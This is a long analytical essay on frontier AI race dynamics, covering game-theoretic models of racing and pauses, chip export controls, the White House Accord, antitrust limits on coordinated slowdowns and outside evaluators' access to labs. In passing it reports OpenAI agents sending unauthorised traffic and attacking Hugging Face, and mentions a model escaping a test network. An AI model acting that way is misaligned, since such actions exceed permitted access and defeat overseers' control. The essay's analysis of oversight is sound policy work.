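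The defenders' replies are strongest where Amodei has asked for the opposite of what a company hoping to hide behind regulation would want. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they comply with the new law, and he wants most state governments' powers to stay intact. However, asking for these provisions commits his company to little until Congress acts.

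Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, observes that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it. Those early calls are harder to explain as self-interest, because he had no incumbent position to protect. Sinha, although sceptical of the plan, sees another problem with the regulatory capture argument: the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them.

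By then, Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. The delay would be a greater sacrifice for a company that cared only about being first, so it is a more credible signal than any letter. But rivals can't easily tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready on time.

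Anthropic also bars new frontier models from helping to develop their successors for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days. A sceptic will notice that his own company's wait is shorter. He could answer that a company waiting alone falls further behind its rivals each day, while a law would delay them too.

Rivals may copy a practice without trusting the company that began it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in those practices. thezvi likes the idea but notes that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

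### Tighter chip controls alongside a slowdown

Amodei pairs his slowdown plan with tighter limits on China's access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips in or using them remotely in other countries. In November he backed three bills on chip controls.

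Chinese critics treat these requests as the real message. A rival has reason to give chip controls more weight than a promise of future restraint, because the controls take effect at once and cost American sellers money, while whoever makes the promise gives up little until they keep it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from creating a technological chokepoint. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

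Sinha uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to argue against the pairing. He calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because Amodei assumes that the laggard will sprint and wants to stop it with export controls. In the model, a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data with Beijing about AI incidents. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the debate teacher Stefan Bauschard also worries about how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

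The same model also supports a defence of chip controls, because they make a unilateral pause much safer and a mutual one only slightly harder to reach. Suppose, in the first row of the table, that chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 97%. The laggard becomes a little less willing to cooperate, as the level of fear at which it would join a pause rises from 3.7 to 4.0. But its chance of overtaking a paused leader falls from 33% to 12%, and the leader becomes willing to pause however little it fears catastrophe.

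Whether export controls would have that effect depends on how much Chinese companies need American chips. Anthropic argues that these companies have excellent researchers but are held back by a shortage of compute. It says they have kept close to the frontier by using loopholes in the controls and distilling American models. If so, tighter enforcement would give American companies more room to slow. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow too, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Export controls are part of his answer, and they may also reassure American politicians such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, who fears that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

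Beijing can learn little from the controls about what Washington would do with its lead, because a government would want them as protection whether it planned to slow down or to dominate. Beijing would learn far more from an offer to ease them once inspectors had confirmed that China was holding back, because a government that wanted permanent superiority would give up much more by honoring that offer than one that planned to slow down.

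## The view that readiness changes little

Preparing for a slowdown may matter much less than the rewards of leading. On this view, companies race because the leader wins customers, money and talent, and slowdown tools don't change that. A related argument is that a reliable way to slow down makes developers feel safer moving fast, so they take more risks, which offsets some of the tools' safety benefit.

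The incentive to race could even grow while governments and companies are still building the tools for a slowdown. In a podcast episode, 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' worth of progress in that month.

### The contest and the shared danger

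In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the race comes from the prize. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and each laboratory chooses its capability share at the start and keeps it fixed.

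Going slower gives safety research more time, and in the model a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Going slower also means living longer with each dangerous AI system. With the model's numbers, the added safety knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure, so delay usually makes the takeoff safer.

The laboratories still hurry, partly because they are competing for commercial leadership. One of them will win a prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving early improves its chances. If three laboratories are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, but a laboratory a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance.

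The three laboratories also hurry because each considers only its own loss from a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

Suppose the three laboratories are considering one more month of delay. If all three wait, nobody's chance of winning changes, and each loses 0.25% of its payoff because the money comes later. The month is worthwhile if it cuts the total hazard by at least 0.25%. (When the risk is small, 1% of hazard is roughly one percentage point of catastrophe risk.) A laboratory that waits alone loses another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win, for a total of 2.75%. Its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would, so it will wait only if a joint delay would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the reduction the three would require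 if they decided together.

The difference in speed is very large:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
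| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan gives all of these figures except the 37 months, which follow from the model's formula for arrival dates. The common rule would maximize the laboratories' combined earnings. It leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

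Racing raises the risk by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. The share due to the contest for the prize depends on which force is removed first. Ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the laboratories first count all the hazard they add, the risk drops to 33%, and then ending the contest closes only another 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, and either one alone would produce much slower racing. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the benefit of waiting needs three times as much safety to make up for losing ground.

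The prize explains less of the race if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Ending the contest then closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%. The ignored danger to others therefore explains slightly more of the race than the prize does.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The model also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that amount. It therefore calculates how strong the prize would have to be to explain an assumed speed of racing, rather than predicting how hard companies will race.

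No strength of contest fits some plausible inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. The published forecasts that Gan cites have medians from 9 to 18 months. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so a laboratory can reduce its exposure by moving through it faster. If the contest keeps the strength it had in the 18-month case, laboratories facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their computing power into capability research. Ending the contest still closes about 91% of the gap, so the prize still matters.

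The fit also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Laboratories' impatience and disregard for the danger to others are then enough to push them past 50% without any prize. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, which would put the model in this range. But those estimates aren't conditional on a takeoff at full speed, so the model's figure should be higher.

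Failure also occurs if a year's pause for safety research would still leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models rather than from training new ones.

### Whether readiness leaves the prize untouched

Gan's model rules out one of the main ways readiness could help. Each laboratory chooses a single speed for the whole takeoff, so it can't respond to what its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms hold back because they can watch each other and retaliate. Gan leaves detection and response to a separate model of agreements between countries. Gan's result therefore shows only that monitoring does little if it changes neither what a laboratory gains from a head start nor how it responds to its rivals.

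An expected slowdown could change the value of a head start. If arriving early mattered half as much, the laboratories would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. A smaller change would still have a large effect. In the earlier deterrence example, a 40% chance of a slowdown reduced the average value of a lead by 30%. If it weakened the contest by the same proportion, the hazard reduction needed to justify another month of delay would fall from 8.3% to 6%. The other cases in the paper imply that capability research would then take between 11% and 25% of computing power, and that the risk would be between 53% and 66%, before counting any benefit from the slowdown itself.

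Readiness could have a large effect even in the most detailed model behind the view that it changes little. As with deterrence, the effect depends on how much of the lead would survive a slowdown.

Some versions of readiness would remove the contest. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In the model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their algorithms is a step toward this. But real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released.

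Readiness wouldn't normally change the number of competitors, which matters about as much. The risk rises from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four or five, each of which puts as much into capability research as the model allows.

### Pledges that yield to competition

A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone:

| Capability share of the one restrained laboratory | Share its rivals choose | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three hold back equally | Part of the joint benefit achieved alone |
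|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow a little in each row because the prize is large. With a smaller prize, they might speed up in response to slight restraint. A voluntary promise by all three to adopt the slowest pace wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

Two leading companies have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. A revision in April 2025 allows OpenAI to relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards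 stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than 80,000 Hours suggests when it summarises the revision as permission to cut corners when somebody else does.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

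The table partly justifies Anthropic's approach, since a company that stops alone gives up its position and removes only about a quarter of the danger that a common rule would. But a pledge to pause that depends on having a lead is weakest when the race is closest. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing may seldom be met.

Both policies also depend on facts about rivals that a company can't easily verify. OpenAI has to know how good another developer's safeguards are, and Anthropic has to know how far ahead of its rivals it is. Outside inspectors could supply some of this information. Until they do, each company decides for itself whether competition excuses it, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

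### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

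1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
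4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies will also meet to agree on safety standards. They accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but for now there are no penalties. When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding" (Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026)). Each company can choose its own auditor, and the Accord specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

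Gan finds that the Accord does not slow the race. No clause limits how fast a company may develop AI, so each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits might still lead companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%. Turning the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company could still choose its speed.

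This is only weak evidence that a slowdown capability would achieve little, because the Accord provides so little of that capability. It includes some monitoring, but the results go to each company's board and the company need not publish them, so rivals learn nothing they could rely on. It has no trigger for a slowdown, no rule for ending one, nobody to settle disputes and no enforcement. It also gives the companies no exemption from competition law, and Gan notes that even their regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement that included these things might affect the race quite differently.

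### When a brake makes speed feel safer

People who feel better protected sometimes take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The driver gets home sooner but loses some of the safety the brakes provided.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied this at a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Some of the cabs had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. The others were the same except that they had ordinary brakes. The cabs had 747 accidents over three years. Those with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Observers also rode as passengers on 113 trips without telling the drivers they were being observed. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more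 conflicts with other traffic.

Not every safety measure has this effect. Cohen and Einav studied American seat-belt laws and found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made people drive less carefully. Drivers notice better brakes at every junction, but a seat belt makes no difference until there is a crash.

Nobody appears to have tested for risk compensation among AI developers by comparing how a laboratory behaves before and after it gets a reliable way to stop. The nearest thing is a result in Gan's model. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they would raise their capability share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would still fall, but only to 66%. The speedup would cancel about a quarter of the benefit, and up to a third in other cases. The laboratories in the model speed up because another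 month of delay removes less danger once they know more about safety, not because they feel safer.

Developers that overrate a slowdown capability could end up worse off than if they had none. Suppose the capability would prevent 40% of accidents, but a developer thinks it would prevent 80%. If the developer wanted to keep its risk the same as before, it would take five times as many chances. Since the capability would fail to prevent 60% of accidents, the actual risk would be three times as high as before. This is an extreme case, because few people take enough extra risk to cancel all the safety they think they have gained. But it is a good reason to test the tools before relying on them and to publish the failures.

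Taxi drivers also lose almost nothing by braking, whereas a developer that sets off a slowdown may lose a training run worth billions of dollars. Risk compensation therefore seems more likely with a tool that causes little loss when used, such as a way to shut down one misbehaving model, than with one that would stop the whole company for months.

Politicians and the public could compensate too. After signing the Accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology would work as intended (The Western Journal). A more confident Congress may see less need for a law. Senator Elizabeth Warren fears this reliance on the companies and called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress propose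 mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams. But he might have taken that position without the Accord, so it is not evidence that the audits made anyone complacent.

### What monitoring could make possible later

Monitoring may make a binding rule possible later, even if it doesn't slow the race now. The common rule in Gan's model limits how much of its computing power each laboratory uses for capability research. Enforcing it would require someone to measure that share and distinguish capability research from safety work and customer services. A government that passed such a law without trained inspectors, agreed definitions or access to the companies could not enforce it for some time.

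OpenAI treats voluntary measures as a foundation of this kind. Its June 2026 *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists companies' voluntary commitments to the White House among the existing US building blocks of a safety framework. The Accord could add outside auditors who know the companies well and standards that several companies already follow.

Under the Accord, those auditors check whether a company's controls on dangerous capabilities and behaviour are working. That experience would help with a slowdown triggered by a failed test, but much less with a limit on speed, because the Accord doesn't require anyone to record how a company divides its computing power. Adding that record to the audits would be a small change compared with imposing the limit itself.

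The voluntary stage could also last indefinitely. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent move away from government examination and towards what Trump called "self-policing". The new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Trump said its purpose is to keep America in the lead.

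The monitoring may be worth building even if a later rule is unlikely. In the model, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months cuts the risk from 75% to 47%. If monitoring built now raised the chance of such a rule from 10% to 20%, it would lower the expected risk by 2.8 percentage points, even if no company slowed down until the rule took effect.

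## Could the capability be used in time?

A slowdown capability changes a rival's plans only if the rival believes it would work. In the deterrence example, racing stopped being worthwhile once r, the chance that the capability works when somebody wants to use it, passed about 0.63. For the capability to work, the law has to permit the slowdown, someone has to be able to check whether each developer is complying, and the other developers have to be able to respond before one that cheats gets too far ahead. If these three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 86% for r to reach 0.63. If the agreement had only a 50% chance of being legal, the capability would not deter racing in that example, even if the other two conditions were certain to hold.

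### Whether competitors may agree to slow

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

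The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Felstead compares the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and sees little danger when each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement to challenge. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Features such as firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification and penalties for leaving would make rivals believe in a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

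Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not party to any deal. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials don't.

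These costs would penalize the companies that slowed down. Suppose, hypothetically, that a joint slowdown is worth $1 billion to a company, but there is a 20% chance that a court will order the company to pay triple damages for a $2 billion harm. The expected damages are $1.2 billion, so the company would refuse to take part even if it were sure its rivals would comply. American courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company could abandon the pause without paying for the breach.

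Existing antitrust safe harbours offer little protection for a coordinated slowdown. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act as only partial. Under that act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that has notified the government faces lower damages. But the act is meant for companies that do research together, and a pause is an agreement not to do some research. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down together with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Courts are likely to treat the second more favourably, but it would not slow any company down.

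A 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also of limited use. The agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust trouble. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn each other that a model had found a way out of a test network. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing.

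The agencies once had broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Trump administration took public comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had not issued one when the newsletter appeared.

Government involvement could reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department can issue a business-review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. New guidelines could explain when a safety pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Both would limit only the agencies' own actions, so states and private plaintiffs could still sue, although a judge might find the agencies' view persuasive.

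A statute would do more. If Congress ordered developers to stop whenever a model crossed a set threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, so it would be hard to accuse of conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Congress could instead exempt slowdown agreements without requiring anyone to join. That would be enough for developers willing to slow if others do, but it would not bind a rival that wanted to race regardless.

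*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance, but he also suggested that the existing rules were enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. That may be true of sharing information about threats or testing models together, but an agreement on the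 speed of development could still break antitrust law.

Companies also face a real threat of lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new case that challenges alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. The filing does not show that the companies did anything wrong, but they now have to defend themselves even though they have no formal slowdown agreement.

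Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have permitted a joint slowdown by early December 2026. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still outlining principles for a possible law, including speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. If Congress imposed those limits directly, companies could comply without an exemption. For now, each developer can lawfully stop on its own. Several could even stop in the same week if each decided independently, but none could count on the others not to resume.

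### What the evaluators were promised and what they can see

Embedded evaluators could start work sooner because, as Holland & Knight points out, a company can admit them without coordinating with its competitors. Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. He wanted them to examine how companies train models as well as the finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms he offered in September. Evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, could talk directly to employees, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

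By 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had company hardware and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

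Other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which was reviewing a risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons, was in this tier. The middle tier receives more information and has publication rights similar to METR's. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

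Anthropic withholds architecture details from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It also keeps the six evaluators' work separate, so that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see it. These restrictions reduce the chance of a leak, but an evaluator who can't see the architecture may miss one way of cheating on a slowdown, because a better architecture can make a model more capable without using more chips.

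thezvi concluded in December that the companies had done something useful by letting evaluators in, but had not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised. Some security professionals had doubts about the numbers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people might still be enough to notice a large forbidden training run, which is a much narrower task than auditing everything a company does.

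Evaluators also have no power to act on what they find. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. For a coordinated slowdown, somebody else with the authority to respond would have to receive the evaluator's report.

### A test of inside access

Another METR project shows how much an outsider can learn from inside a company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

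METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evidence included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Someone looking only at released models could have missed the change. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public record alone was consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress.

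Counting chips would not have revealed the speedup either. METR was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. An agreement that limited only chips could therefore leave much progress unrestricted.

Even with this access, METR could measure the pace only roughly. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate of the speedup was wider, from 1.3 to 3. If an agreement had limited companies to 1.5 times the earlier pace, a year of internal scores would barely have been enough to show a breach. A complete halt would be easier to check, because any new, more capable model would break it. The milder slowdown that Amodei prefers to a pause may therefore be harder to verify.

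The public also saw less than METR did. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, because publishing everything needed to prove that one company was complying might speed up its rivals.

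An inspector could avoid this by reporting only whether a company had kept to the limit. Rivals would then have to trust the inspector instead of checking the evidence themselves, which is harder when each company chooses its own evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. A jointly appointed inspector would help, but if the companies agreed among themselves to act on its reports, they would again face the antitrust problem that Felstead describes.

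Between countries, more of the evidence would have to come from physical equipment. The verified pause that Gan studies relies on Plan A's declarations, chip counts and audited data centres. Gan leaves open how well these methods would work for AI. Combined with METR's experience and the plans described earlier, they suggest the following limits:

| What an inspector wants to know | Best available check | What could escape it |
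|---|---|---|
| How many chips a developer has | Sales records and counts at declared sites | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Whether it is training a new model | Access to audited clusters and internal records | A run at an undeclared site, or one that looks from outside like ordinary customer use |
| How much AI is speeding up its research | Scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff | Small changes in pace, and better methods that need no extra chips |

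Even people with full access may not understand a warning in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, the month the agents attacked Hugging Face. The engineers were examining their own company's systems and had no reason to expect deception by a rival. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, even with the company's cooperation. A government checking a hostile country could easily need longer.

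### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how much time a country has to answer a rival's secret advance, and how that time changes as a pause continues. In the main example, the leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research. The stock of compute keeps doubling every six months.

In the model, four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats on the first day takes 12 months to catch up. If it waits two years, it has four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months. The time does not fall to a quarter because the follower also borrows from the leader's discoveries, and this borrowing does not speed up as compute grows.

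A simpler version of the model, with constant research speeds, gives the catch-up time as

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by borrowing, and a is the speed of its own research. Growing compute raises a, so T falls even though G has not changed.

The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own research. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 of the pause, it catches up in 8.61 months. An inspector who needs ten months to find a secret project would have been quick enough at the start of the pause, but would be too late by month 12.

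Gan works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly and gets away with it receives 3.2, while the country still pausing gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

If inspectors have a chance p of catching the cheat in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than 2.5 once p is above about 32%. If inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when m is about 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the detection rate they need.

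Each country will also accept monitoring only if it costs no more than the country gains by pausing together instead of racing. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27m and the gain is 1.5, so the agreement works only if the window is at least 27 × 0.383 / 1.5, or about 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it worth paying, for a gain of 1.5? |
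|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would usually succeed. If a government insisted on a 90% chance of catching its rival in time, monitoring would cost about 5.2 on the first day by the same formula, more than three times what the agreement is worth. A cautious government might therefore refuse a deal that is workable under the model.

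### What lengthens or shortens an agreement

Changing one condition at a time moves the last month in which the agreement can hold:

| Condition | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
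| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

A two-month delay in restarting brings the end of the agreement forward by eight months. Governments might take that long just to agree on what an inspector's evidence meant. Keeping staff and computers ready to restart would therefore help hold the agreement together, but would also make leaving easier for either side.

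Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors check. Without this, it learns about safety half as fast. In Gan's simulation, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause by 32%. If the same cut applies to the 10% risk that the example assumes when both countries comply, the payoff from pausing rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring, so the agreement can last until month 25.5. Most of this benefit would disappear if verifying the safety work made monitoring much more expensive.

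Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8 of the 36-month pause. By then, a cheater would not have enough time to catch up before the planned restart.

All of these dates come from an illustrative calibration, so governments should not plan around a specific one such as month 18.9. Gan takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and chooses the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence to guide the choice.

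Different assumptions about danger change the result greatly. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if the two countries race from the start and 2.3% if they complete the pause. A leader that caught its rival cheating early would then prefer to keep waiting, because joining the race would be too dangerous. It could not credibly threaten to restart until safety research had made racing less deadly, which takes 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement holds only from that point until month 10.4.

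The model may also overstate the advantage of cheating, because it treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Cheating would then matter only if a temporary lead were useful, perhaps for attacking or threatening a rival country. But the model leaves out false alarms and the security risks of letting foreign inspectors in, which would make an agreement harder to sustain.

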